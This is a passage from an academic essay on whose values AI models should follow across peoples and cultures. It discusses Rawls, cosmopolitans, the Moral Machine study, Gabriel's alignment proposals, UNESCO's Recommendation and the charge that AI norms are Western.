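It first asks that the model follow local customs by default, such as using the country's polite forms of address, knowing the dates of Ramadan and choosing local examples. These defaults violate no human right, and Rawls's criteria require only that the government consult the groups concerned, including non-Muslim ones. His critics could also accept the defaults if users can change them. A Christian might reasonably mind if her model wished her a good fast every morning and she couldn't stop it.

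The second request is for the model to defend reserving high office for Muslims when a student asks whether the rule is fair. Rawls tolerates the rule and expects officials to defend the law in public, so a model that sets out the government's reasons would be helping them. But a decent people also hears and answers objections. If the model hides the objections, or tells the student that only ignorant people raise them, it undermines the consultation that made Kazanistan decent.

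Cosmopolitans reject the rule itself and would object to a tutor that teaches a Christian girl that her exclusion is fair. Both they and Rawls could accept an answer that attributes the defence to the government and reports critics' objections. The two sides still disagree about whether liberal governments may press Kazanistan to change the rule, but the developer doesn't have to settle that before deciding what the tutor should say.

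Finally, suppose the government asks the developer to conceal legal rights from women. Kazanistan's law lets a divorced woman keep the property she brought into the marriage, but officials want the model to leave this out when a woman asks. Rawls's list of human rights includes personal property. A society does not secure a right for people if it deliberately keeps them from learning about it, so the request fails even by his modest standard. The critics would also refuse, needing only the claim that this woman counts as much as anyone else.

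The case is harder for Rawls if the hidden right is not on his list, such as a right to a university scholarship. He could still object that officials must defend the law publicly, which they can't do while hiding it, and that women's representatives would demand an explanation. But suppose those representatives are older women who approve of the concealment. Women have then been consulted, yet a nineteen-year-old woman still doesn't know about the scholarship. A cosmopolitan would say that no delegate could give up the young woman's claim to the information. Rawls could reply that the concealment harms a fundamental interest of hers whatever the delegates say, but that reply appeals to her interests as an individual, which comes close to the cosmopolitan view.

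### Declining to build is not intervening

The comparison so far wrongly assumes that a developer stands in roughly the same relation to Kazanistan as a liberal people does. Rawls's duty of non-intervention forbids peoples, acting through their governments, to coerce a decent people. A company that declines to build a tailored model has sent no troops and imposed no sanctions, and Kazanistan remains as free to govern itself as before.

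Private groups also have more freedom than governments in Rawls's theory. Freeman says that liberal citizens and associations may publicly criticize a decent society and even boycott it. If they may refuse all dealings with Kazanistan, a company may presumably refuse to write one particular defence of its laws. But if the company's own government ordered it to withhold the model until Kazanistan opened its courts to Christians, that would be a sanction, and Rawls would oppose it.

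His duty of assistance doesn't fill the gap. It covers societies that lack the means to establish just or decent institutions, and it ends once they have them, as Kazanistan already does. A society without working courts might have a claim to AI tools that would help it build them, but that wouldn't give its government a claim to a chatbot that takes its side.

Toleration in Rawls's sense involves respect as well as restraint. A company that adapted its model to Danish holidays but refused to do so for Muslim ones would be treating Kazanistan, Rawls's example of a decent Muslim people, with contempt. Respect gives Kazanistan a claim to equal treatment when it asks for what others get. It has no claim to a service that the company offers nobody, and the company can refuse such a request without calling Kazanistan indecent.

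### When there are only a few suppliers

A defender of Kazanistan can answer that declining to supply a model is harmless only if someone else will supply it. Suppose that a few companies in two or three countries make all the capable models, and that Kazanistan cannot afford to build one. If each company offers only its standard version, Kazanistan's schools and courts must accept foreign rules or do without the models. Outsiders would then shape the country's institutions in a way that its people could not refuse without an unreasonable sacrifice, even though no government had coerced anyone.

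Rawls's discussion of trade leaves room for this argument. He assumed that the richer nations would not monopolize the market, form a cartel or act as an oligopoly. On that assumption, he thought representatives who did not know whether their economy was large or small would agree to fair standards for a competitive market. He added that peoples would have to correct any unjustified distributive effects of their cooperative organizations. A world with three suppliers of capable AI violates his assumption, so his approval of free trade does not show that the suppliers may do as they like.

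His own method gives some idea of what should replace it. A representative who doesn't know whether her people makes AI models or only buys them would worry that a supplier could cut off her country's hospitals during a dispute. She would probably want reliable access at a fair price, and enough control to adapt a model for public institutions. The representative of a small liberal people would want the same, so the argument applies to dependent peoples in general.

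The argument supports a duty to supply a usable model and let local institutions adapt it. Kazanistan should therefore get a model that uses its forms of address and recognizes its holidays. Its education ministry could also write the official case for reserving high office and give it to the model as a clearly labelled source. A people's dependence on a supplier is a reason to give it the means to speak for itself, but it is hard to see how that dependence could oblige a foreign company to argue on its behalf.

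If the whole country depends on one model, Kazanistan has a stronger claim against the developer, but that dependence gives no support to concealing women's rights. A woman who asks the model about her property also has nowhere else to turn, which strengthens her claim against Kazanistan.

The argument is strong if every good model comes from abroad and runs only on the supplier's servers, even for a people that could build a poor model of its own. It is weaker if Kazanistan can download a good model and run it on its own computers, because a single company's refusal then matters much less.

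It also does not settle who has the duty. Rawls's principles bind peoples, so the peoples whose companies dominate the market would be responsible first. They could agree on fair terms of supply, much as Rawls imagined peoples agreeing on fair terms of trade, and require their companies to follow those terms. For now, governments that seek national models, such as the UAE government, negotiate with the companies directly.

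## 2018–2021: National or global principles for AI

Before chatbots, people argued more about the values of self-driving cars than about those of any other machine. For *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues built an online game in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and someone has to die. The player sees one picture of the car staying on course and another of it swerving, and clicks on the outcome they prefer. In one example, staying on course kills three elderly people who are crossing against the signal, and swerving kills a man, a woman and a boy inside the car.

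Each session had 13 such dilemmas. They varied in nine factors, including how many people were in danger, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The game went online in June 2016 and eventually ran in ten languages. Over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

Awad and colleagues then estimated how much each factor changed a character's chance of being spared. Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character was 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than an old one.

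They also scored each of the 130 countries with at least 100 players on the nine factors and grouped those with the most similar scores, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster combines Latin America with France and some territories under French influence. Players in the Eastern cluster cared much less about sparing the young. Those in the Southern cluster had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people.

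### What the clusters leave open

None of the three clusters is a people, though they may look like moral communities that could each have a car designed for them. Japan and Saudi Arabia share a cluster because their nine scores are similar, but they have never claimed to govern anything together. The researchers also sorted players by the location of their device. Since most residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, the country's scores may be a poor measure of Emiratis' views.

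Many of the differences are also in how strongly players hold a preference. Players in two clusters might agree that a car should spare one child over one old man, and disagree only when the choice is between one child and several old people.

Turning the data into a rule would require deciding how to weight the answers. One country had 448,125 players and another had 101, so the first had over 4,000 times the influence of the second in the worldwide figures, which pool everyone's decisions. The clustering counted each country once. Neither method gives each person or each people an equal say, and the data cannot show which weighting is fair.

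The players were also self-selected, and Awad and colleagues admit that the sample may not match the populations of the players' countries. They describe the players as probably close to the internet-connected, technically minded people who take an interest in driverless cars. They were reassured that countries culturally closer to the United States gave answers more similar to American ones, with a correlation of 0.49. That makes the differences between countries more believable, but even a perfect sample would only show what people prefer. For example, players in more unequal countries were more inclined to spare characters of high status. If a flawless survey confirmed that most people in one of those countries would have the car kill a homeless man to save an executive, the homeless man could still ask what justifies it.

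Awad and colleagues do not think majority opinion should decide the matter. They note that a German ethics commission had already rejected distinctions by age, contrary to one of the players' strongest preferences. They argue that officials should still know what the public thinks, partly because people will not buy cars whose rules they find unacceptable. In their manuscript, they also wrote that for machine ethics to be truly universal, all people in all countries should share its preferences. Hardly any rule could pass this test. For example, a ban on helping torturers can apply justifiably to every model in the world even though torturers dislike it.

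### Gabriel's case for looking beyond the nation

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher then at the London AI laboratory DeepMind, cited the Moral Machine when he argued that data about people's beliefs cannot by themselves settle what AI ought to do. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, also doubted that finding the true moral theory would settle that question. Following Rawls, he expected reasonable people to keep disagreeing about how to live, so a machine that acted on one moral doctrine would impose it on everyone who rejected it. He looked instead for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair.

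Gabriel first considered aligning AI with the principles of justice of the society in which it operates. Americans already do something like this when they criticize parole algorithms for violating the ideas of fairness behind their criminal justice system. He allowed that non-liberal societies might also have principles their members endorse for different reasons. If people live under principles they have endorsed, nobody is imposing values on them.

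The proposal requires the principles to have "the right kind of support", which already rules out many of them. For example, a government that restricts what chatbots may tell people about gay rights can hardly claim that its gay residents endorse the restriction.

Gabriel nevertheless gave three reasons to look for global principles. The first concerned oppression. Some harmful practices are popular, and he argued that governing a territory does not in itself give anyone the right to decide how AI is used there.

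Gabriel is right about this, but the argument only supports limits. A developer who refuses to help police track down dissidents needs a rule that the dissidents' own society cannot waive, but not a worldwide principle for how an AI tutor in Denmark explains pensions. The argument also requires someone to decide which practices are oppressive, and the government with the gay-rights law would deny that it oppresses anyone. A Californian company could apply American principles, but then it would be imposing its values on others, which Gabriel wanted to avoid. He therefore needs some global agreement on where the limits lie, and the argument from oppression does not show that there is any.

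Gabriel also saw a risk among societies that oppress nobody. The psychologist Joshua Greene has argued that decent people come into conflict because their groups have different commonsense views of what is right. Gabriel feared that AI aligned with each society's principles would recreate those conflicts.

Whether national models can accommodate disagreement between countries depends on whether their answers have to be reconciled. Germany and the United States can keep different laws on Holocaust denial. But if a mother in Madrid and a father in Riyadh each ask their own country's model who should have custody of their daughter, each may get a confident answer in their own favour, and the girl cannot live full-time in both places.

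Lawyers handle such cases with rules that determine which country's law applies without changing any country's family law. AI needs something similar. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) list several candidates for the law a model should follow, such as the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, or where the developer, the user or the people affected are. They also consider it an open question whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose. The parents' dispute therefore calls for an agreement about jurisdiction, which is easier to reach than one about family life.

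Global principles could cause conflict too. Rawls thought that peoples treated as inferiors become bitter. A people that believes foreigners wrote its AI norms may resent them even if they are sensible.

Gabriel's remaining reason was that advanced AI may be a global technology that is hard to divide into national versions. He compared it to the internet, whose basic protocols still matter everywhere despite governments' efforts to localize it.

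### Human rights as common ground

Gabriel described three routes to global principles. One is to find principles that people already share, and human rights are his main candidate. Some people accept them because they think life is sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state, and others because human rights have reduced suffering. He cited work that finds justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. If he is right, there is an overlapping consensus on human rights.

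This route protects individual persons, since each human being holds the rights. But most of the evidence of agreement comes from scholars and governments, through traditions of thought and treaties. A Confucian argument for free speech shows that a Confucian could accept free speech, but not whether people in a particular Confucian society do.

Gabriel saw a trade-off in choosing the rights. Rights against harm have wide support, but they give a model little guidance when nobody is about to be harmed. Rights to goods such as health care and education would guide it more, but fewer people agree on them. He also pointed out that human rights mainly concern how states treat individuals, so it is unclear what they require of an AI system.

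*A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022), which Gabriel co-wrote with Prabhakaran, Mitchell and others, partly fills that gap by noting that companies have responsibilities as well as states. Under the United Nations' guiding principles of 2011, a business should identify, prevent and mitigate the risks its work creates for human rights. A company that withholds information to please a government therefore cannot treat the effect on users as solely the government's responsibility.

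Critics say that collective goods are hard to express in the language of rights. This objection is particularly relevant to peoples, whose shared language would be an example of such a good. Prabhakaran and colleagues largely concede the point, and claim only that respecting human rights is necessary for ethical AI, not that it is enough. They reply to relativists that human rights are a minimal response to threats that modern institutions pose to human dignity, and that communities can build on this baseline in their own ways. They also answer the charges that human rights are a Western imposition and neglect non-human life.

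On this view, a people may add norms to the baseline but not remove any from it. Estonian speakers could ask for more than human rights guarantee. The resident who asks about gay rights could appeal to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes a right to receive information "regardless of frontiers". Someone other than her government would have to interpret the Declaration, as with any human-rights baseline.

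Developers can also adopt human rights principles and later drop them. Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, included principles based on the Universal Declaration in the constitution it published for the model in 2023. Kolt and colleagues report that the revised constitution does not incorporate such texts. This need not have made Claude worse, since a model can respect human rights without a document that cites the Declaration. But Kolt and colleagues complain that such decisions are often opaque and get too little public input, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that a company's commitment to human rights will last.

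### Choosing behind a veil, or by vote

Gabriel's next approach applies Rawls's veil of ignorance to AI. He expected people behind the veil to want safe AI and to rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thought they would want opportunities for human control and oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. On a strong version of this idea, AI would have to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as aligned.

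Like Beitz and Pogge, Gabriel applied the veil to the whole world, again with persons as the units. He did not discuss Rawls's own choice of peoples as the parties to international principles. That choice affects the result, because a representative of a people would worry about losing access to foreign models or control over its schools, and might not care whether the world's poorest person gains first.

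Individuals behind the veil might still give peoples some power, for example to protect small languages. Gabriel also expected them to choose different principles for a personal assistant, a commercial service and a system used in education or welfare. They could plausibly let users control their own assistants and give local citizens more control over the welfare system.

The last route is social choice, the study of how to combine individual views into a collective decision. A machine could add up people's preferences, but Gabriel warned that many people have preferences about how others live, including whom they have sex with. Counting these preferences automatically would let a majority that dislikes gay people restrict what gay people may do. Economists have also proved that no method of combining rankings can satisfy a few modest conditions at once.

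An example shows the difficulty, and why it matters who votes. Suppose three peoples have to agree on how AI models everywhere should treat requests for a picture that one religion forbids, and that the members of each people all agree with one another.

| People | Population | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 million | Show it | Warn first | Refuse |
| B | 25 million | Warn first | Refuse | Show it |
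| C | 15 million | Refuse | Show it | Warn first |

People C ranks the warning last because its members would rather see the picture without comment than have every model attach a warning to their faith. With one vote per people, showing the picture beats warning by two votes to one, warning beats refusing, and refusing beats showing. No option beats both of the others, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome. If the first vote is between showing and warning, showing wins and then loses to refusing, but if it is between warning and refusing, warning wins and then loses to showing.

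With one vote per person, people A's 60 million members win every comparison and the model shows the picture. The result is stable, but the votes of B and C have no effect on it. If C were not unanimous, either count would also hide the members of C who wanted to see the picture.

Gabriel had more hope for discussing and voting on principles than for automatically adding up people's views, because a vote can show that people have actually endorsed a principle and so give it legitimacy. He asked whether such a process should represent individuals or states, but did not answer.

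### Eighty-four documents

Gabriel doubted that a global consensus on AI already existed. The most encouraging evidence came from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, who analysed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in 2019 and found convergence around five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy.

There was less agreement than the list suggests. Gabriel reports that the documents differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. One author might take fairness to mean that a system has no harmful bias, while another might think it also requires sharing AI's benefits. Many of these authors may have accepted only the same word, but an overlapping consensus requires them to accept the same principle.

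The 84 documents also did not represent persons or peoples. Private companies produced the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were underrepresented. Gabriel concluded that talk of a consensus might be premature. He wanted a consensus that included all cultures, gave concrete guidance, and lasted after people had seen the principles in practice.

### UNESCO's Recommendation

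UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has a wider membership and was already working on its own text. Its General Conference had asked for one in November 2019. An expert group wrote a first draft, which UNESCO (2020) revised after a consultation and sent to governments for comment. In early 2021 UNESCO's staff worked through the governments' comments, and governments then negotiated the wording. According to the *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021), the draft before them contained four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas. According to UNESCO, 193 member states adopted the text in November 2021 by acclamation, without a counted vote.

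Under UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (printed edition, 2022), states apply the provisions voluntarily, through their own laws and institutions and in conformity with international human rights law. Its stated objectives include protecting human rights and respecting cultural diversity "in all stages of the AI system life cycle". The preamble warns that rapid AI development could disrupt local and regional ethical standards, and notes the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples.

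The Recommendation comes close to letting each state set its own AI norms, provided they respect human rights. Human rights law limits how states may apply it, while cultural diversity is one of several things they should respect. A government would therefore struggle to cite the Recommendation in defence of a cultural norm that violates human rights. But the Recommendation is voluntary, so it would not by itself force that government to change anything. It also gives companies ethical guidance, and states are supposed to involve them.

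The approval of 193 governments is better evidence of agreement than the 84 documents, since poor countries had seats too. It does less to show that peoples consented. The Sámi live in four member states and had no vote of their own, and an unelected government may never have asked its population. Rawls would at least want to know whether such a government had consulted the groups in its society. Even a democratic government's approval shows little if its parliament and public hardly discussed the text.

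The terms also made it easy to agree, because each government would decide how much of the text to apply. A government's agreement is therefore little evidence that it would accept a binding norm. A cosmopolitan might not mind, because she thinks a person's claim to fair treatment never depended on their government's approval. But someone who values self-government and wants to use the Recommendation to justify binding norms for a people would need better evidence that the people had helped to make them.

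Since 2021 UNESCO has worked to get the Recommendation applied. An undated summary page, *UNESCO AI Ethics and Governance Framework*, lists two tools. One assesses how ready a state is to implement the Recommendation, and the other helps AI project teams examine the ethical effects of their work. Both could improve what governments and developers do, but neither lets a people approve or reject a norm. The United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic write their models' rules, rejoined UNESCO in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

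## 2020–2026: The charge that universal AI norms are Western

Critics of AI ethics have argued since 2020 that the norms developers call universal are Western. Even a norm that 193 governments approved can look foreign to the people who live under it. Calling a norm Western can mean that it began in the West, that its content favours the individual over the community, that Western firms and states write it, or that it displaces other ways of thinking. Critics often make all four charges at once, and readers then mistake a good reply to one for a reply to the rest.

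The four charges need different kinds of evidence. Historians can trace the origins of the idea of privacy. To show that a norm favours the individual, a critic has to compare what it requires with what people elsewhere value, and then explain why the difference counts against the norm. The charge about authorship needs a list of the people who can actually change a rule. The charge that models displace other ways of thinking is causal, so testing it requires comparing people who use the models with people who don't, or following the same people over several years.

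Much of the criticism draws on *Decolonial AI* (2020), by Mohamed, Png and Isaac, two of whom worked at DeepMind. The paper uses "coloniality" for patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. It also borrows the distinction between a metropole, which has the power to set norms, and a periphery, which has less power and may contest them. Either a state or a technology company can be a metropole. In one of the paper's examples, the British firm Cambridge Analytica tested its election tools in Nigeria and Kenya, partly because data protection law was weaker there than in Britain.

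Kenyans suffered in that example because they had less protection than Britons. An enforced universal norm would have given them the same protection, so the example doesn't support having fewer universal norms.

### Where the norms began

Lists of AI principles usually include fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy. *Whose responsibility?*, a review of responsible AI from an African perspective, reports that scholars often trace these principles to a Western liberal tradition centred on individuals and their rights. *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* traces the concept of dignity to Western philosophy and Christianity. *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024) cites Yarden Katz, who argues that AI was first developed mainly for American military purposes.

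All of this could be true without counting against the norms. Britons learned to inoculate against smallpox from the Ottoman Empire in the eighteenth century, and the method's foreign origin did not make it less effective. Similarly, a norm against helping the police track down dissidents needs a justification, but where the norm originated does not affect whether it has one.

The history is also more mixed than the charge suggests. The Chinese philosopher P. C. Chang and the Lebanese philosopher Charles Malik were among the main drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Hansa Mehta, an Indian delegate, had its first article changed from "all men" to "all human beings". Most of Africa was still under colonial rule in 1948 and had no vote on the text, but African governments attended the 1993 world conference in Vienna that reaffirmed it. Carnegie Council's *Human Rights Should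 be at the Heart of AI and Technology Governance* counts this wide acceptance as an advantage of human rights over newer AI principles. A United Nations University article that draws on Buddhist ethics claims more broadly that cultures' ethical judgments are more often alike than different, citing honesty and compassion as examples.

A norm's origin can still be a reason to examine it more closely. Prabhakaran and colleagues, who defend a human rights approach to AI, concede that the field's researchers come from too few places and mostly frame their work in a Western context. If everyone who discussed a norm came from a dozen universities, they may have missed an objection that a Kenyan farmer would have thought of at once. But that objection would count against the norm only if it were a good one. People have used dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly, which is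 a problem for anyone who wants dignity to guide AI, wherever the concept came from.

### The individual and the community

The charge that the content of the norms is Western is harder to answer. *Whose responsibility?* finds that global frameworks leave out values such as Ubuntu, which emphasizes humanity and interconnectedness, and Ujamaa, a socialist ideal of cooperative economics. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, argues that AI systems treat a person as a bounded, autonomous self, whereas most societies in history have thought that people become persons through their relations with others. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, writes that cultures which put more weight on the community may not see individual rights as important.

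Suppose a young nurse in Accra asks a chatbot whether to take a job in Toronto, and it tells her to do whatever makes her happy. That advice takes a side in an old argument about how to live. Her parents and younger brothers may depend on her, and she may think of herself mainly as a daughter and a sister, so the chatbot should have asked about them. It should also ask a nurse in Lisbon about her family, since she may have a sick father. The criticism of such advice is right, and the obvious remedy is a better universal norm, under which a model asks about a user's ties to other people before giving advice.

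A cosmopolitan can accept this without changing their position. Pogge's individualism settles whose interests count but not what those interests are. The nurse counts as one person, and so does a nun who has given up her property and most of her privacy for her order.

The real disagreement is about members who don't go along with their community. Suppose the nurse's father asks the model on the family's shared account what she has told it about her health. If she is happy for him to know, she can waive her right to privacy. If she isn't, a defender of the community has to argue that his claim to the information outweighs her claim to privacy. Showing that families in Accra usually share such things isn't enough, because she belongs to one of those families and has decided not to.

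Rights can also accommodate communities better than the charge implies. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights (1981) gives rights to peoples and lists each person's duties to family and society, alongside familiar rights such as freedom of conscience. International human rights law also includes cultural rights, which Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues discuss in relation to AI in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025). Some critics revise liberal ideas instead of rejecting them. *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* describes how Mhlambi and Tiribelli use Ubuntu to develop "relational autonomy", the idea that people govern their own lives with and through others.

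### Who speaks for a culture?

In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong describes two ways that people with bad intentions can use cultural differences. A government can say that the local culture does not value privacy, or that it has a conflicting value, such as approval of state intervention. But Wong also criticizes defenders of human rights in AI for neglecting culture, and argues that they need to consider cultural values for both philosophical and practical reasons.

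Governments had used these arguments before. In the spring of 1993, Asian governments met in Bangkok to prepare for the Vienna conference. They declared that human rights are universal, but that the world should bear in mind regional particularities and differences in history, culture and religion. Lee Kuan Yew, who had governed Singapore for three decades, and Mahathir Mohamad, the prime minister of Malaysia, became the best-known defenders of "Asian values". They argued that Asians put family, order and the community before individual liberty, and that this had helped their economies do well.

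Many Asians disagreed. More than a hundred Asian non-governmental organizations had met in Bangkok a few days before the governments did and issued their own declaration, which rejected cultural practices that violate universal rights, including women's rights. Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean opposition leader whom a military court had once sentenced to death, replied to Lee in 1994 that Asia had democratic traditions of its own. He cited Mencius, a Confucian thinker who held that the people may remove a bad king. South Koreans elected Kim president in 1997. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that Asia contains more than half of humanity and has no single set of values.

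A similar problem comes up in arguments about AI. Gardels, in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, contrasts the sovereign individual of the West with a Chinese idea of the person as part of a community, which he traces to Confucian, Buddhist and Daoist beliefs. His evidence for Chinese values in AI is a rule from China's internet regulator, which requires generated content to embody "core socialist values" and forbids calls to overthrow the socialist system. The rule shows what the regulator wants, but it does not come from Confucian thought, and Chinese users had no vote on it.

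Still, attributing the disagreement to rulers does not settle the charge that the norms' content is Western. Polls show that ordinary people in different countries also disagree about sex, authority and family. Censorship may have influenced their answers, but the answers are not simply government propaganda, and it would be condescending to assume that a devout grandmother in Jakarta believes what she does only because of her government.

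### Measuring the values of models

Early studies of American models found that their answers to surveys about values looked Western. In 2023, for example, Atari and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT models answered the World Values Survey most like people from countries culturally close to the United States. These studies didn't establish whether American companies were the cause or whether anyone who trained a model in the usual way would get the same result.

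Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested this by giving two surveys to ten models from American companies and ten from Chinese ones. The first has 36 statements about moral matters such as care, loyalty and purity, which people rate from 1 to 5 by how well each describes them. The second has 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified. Each model answered 20 times in each condition, in English and in Chinese, with instructions that called it Chinese, American or neither. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American people on the moral survey, and 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people on the values questions.

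They treated each set of answers as a list of numbers and adjusted it to remove the effect of a general habit of giving high ratings. They then used cosine similarity to measure how closely the pattern of highs and lows in a model's answers matched that in a person's. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

All the models resembled the Americans more than the Chinese. On the values questions, the average difference in similarity was about 0.30, and it was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. That comparison excludes five of the twenty models because they refused to answer some of the questions. On the moral survey, the main comparison found no sign that the home country of a model's developer mattered. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, changed the answers only slightly.

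A few topics accounted for much of the difference. Chinese respondents rated homosexuality and casual sex as less justifiable than Americans did, and corporal punishment as more justifiable. The models' answers on these topics were closer to the Americans' answers. If anything, the Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did.

China's government requires models to embody socialist values, yet on these surveys models trained by Chinese companies still lean towards American answers. Critics usually charge both that AI companies are Western and that their models' values are, but these results suggest the second can be true without the first. Haslett and colleagues suspect that English training text, training on the output of American models, and the standard practice of training models to be harmless all contribute. They call this speculation,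 because companies keep their training data secret.

Survey answers are also weak evidence of a model's rules. A Chinese model can rate divorce as justifiable and still refuse to discuss the Tiananmen killings of 1989. It is also unclear whether a model ought to match its country's average. If a Chinese father asks whether to hit his son for lying, the answer affects the son, who was not in the survey sample. The average may not describe the father's views either. On the moral survey, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, although the models' answers leaned much further towards the Americans'.

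*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to distrust the exact size of any such lean. It had five models choose between pairs of countries, for example on which has the more interesting culture, either with no context or while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. An earlier audit of an OpenAI model had concluded that it consistently favoured the Global North. The new study found that the task made a large difference. On matters of taste, it shifted the gap between the average ranks of northern and southern countries by an average of 1.9 places in a ranking of 15. All five models ranked northern countries higher than usual when they had no context, which is how researchers normally test them. An American, a French and a Chinese model favoured the Global South overall on these questions, so the developer's country again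 predicted little.

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, gave twenty models 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible choices that express opposite values, such as obedience and autonomy. The models stayed in roughly the same order when the topic, the model's role or the language changed, but their scores could shift by more than a fifth of the scale. No human has taken this test, so it can show that one model is more secular than another, but not that either is Western. Didenko and colleagues also report a study in which response bias explained 81 to 90 per cent of the variation in models' questionnaire answers, compared with 9 to 16 per cent in people's. Haslett and colleagues' adjustment should remove some of this bias, but probably not all.

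The direction in which models lean on moral surveys is still believable, because it is the same in models from two countries and in two languages, and it agrees with the earlier studies. But a claim about the size of the lean, such as that a model is 30 per cent more American than Chinese, would deserve very little trust.

### Do models displace other ways of thinking?

Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, object to how Western values spread rather than to the values themselves. They use "cultural imposition" to mean that the metropole forces its AI systems and regulations on the periphery. They also object to hermeneutical injustice, which here means that the people who build and regulate AI don't accept other societies' ways of understanding the world as legitimate knowledge.

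Their account of the harm relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination, in which someone can arbitrarily restrict your choices whether or not you notice. A company may do this deliberately, by deciding in advance how people can use its model, or by accident. If everyone around you works through the same few models, thinking in other terms takes more effort, and people may eventually stop. Gwagwa and Mollema compare this to the loss of concepts and languages under colonial rule, though colonizers also used violence.

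The surveys in the previous studies can't test this because the researchers questioned models, not the people who use them. *Alignment Debt* (2025) comes a little closer. It reports that people in India cope with models that serve them badly by switching languages, simplifying their questions or giving up on features. These are real burdens, but they don't show that users have adopted anyone's values. A 2025 experiment by Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha provides better evidence. Indian and American participants wrote short texts with or without AI suggestions, and the suggestions made the Indians' writing more like the Americans'. The experiment measured an effect on users, but a change of style in one sitting doesn't show that they lost a concept.

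Schmer-Galunder uses a comparison with forestry to explain why the worst effects might not be visible yet. German foresters in the eighteenth century replaced mixed woodland with rows of timber trees. Output rose, and the damage to the soil only became obvious generations later. The comparison is a fair warning, but a critic could also use it to explain away any lack of evidence. Researchers could look for such effects by spending several years following Ghanaian pupils who use an AI tutor, and comparing how they talk about family, debt or illness with how pupils in similar schools without one do.

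If such a study found a loss, a cosmopolitan would have to count it as a harm, because the pupils would have fewer ideas to live by. Kymlicka had the same worry about small languages. The remedy would depend on the cause. If the tutor knew too little about local culture, it would help to teach it Akan proverbs and Ghanaian history and to let teachers change its lessons. A ban on foreign ideas would further reduce the range of ideas available to the pupils.

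### Who writes the rules

The evidence for the authorship charge is strong. American companies write the rules for many of the most widely used models, and their staff have the final say. Governments also have unequal influence. Mohamed and colleagues point out that India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows at the 2019 G20 summit because they thought it ignored their interests. They also cite the uneven authorship of the 84 AI ethics guidelines. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) calls for a clear statement of who a model is being aligned to and for what purpose, which would at least make such imbalances visible.

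The word "Western" is now too narrow for this complaint, which also applies to China. Gwagwa and Mollema count China among the powers whose approach to regulation could be imposed on others. Mohamed and colleagues quote the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who warned that poorer countries would have to bargain with whichever of China or the United States supplies most of their AI. A Kenyan school that depends on a Chinese model has the same grievance as one that depends on an American model, because in both cases people far away made the rules and the school had no say in them.

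Cosmopolitans often answer that the complaint is itself universalist. Anyone who says that Americans should not impose their norms on Kenyans believes that Kenyans deserve the same respect as Americans, and presumably that this holds everywhere. This is a good answer to a relativist, who cannot explain what is wrong with imposing norms if the imposing culture approves of it. But the objection to who writes the norms survives on cosmopolitan grounds. If each person counts equally, it is hard to defend a procedure in which a few thousand employees can propose and approve changes while hundreds of millions of users can only send feedback.

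Most of the critics who make this charge want better universal norms. Gwagwa and Mollema want global agreement on the main benefits and harms of AI and on essential standards, with smaller countries pooling their interests when they negotiate. They fear that without agreement the rules will fragment and the strongest powers will gain most. Coeckelbergh favours a shared baseline that emerges from dialogue between cultures and leaves room for local interpretation. He doubts that nationalist governments will take part, and suggests as a fallback that states might accept a few minimal rules just to survive. Such a bargain could be worth having, but it would reflect the inequalities of power the critics object to.

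Several critics also distrust giving each culture its own norms. Mohamed and colleagues warn against dividing the world into "West and the rest" and against speaking for the oppressed. In *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, a short conference paper on coloniality and alignment, Zhang and Lu (2026) object to treating "Indigenous communities" or "Global South users" as units with fixed preferences. They point out that a well-paid technology worker and an insecurely employed content moderator in the same country have very different relations to AI. They would give more influence to the people most exposed to harm from AI, wherever they live. This is closer to the all-affected principle than to a vote for each people.

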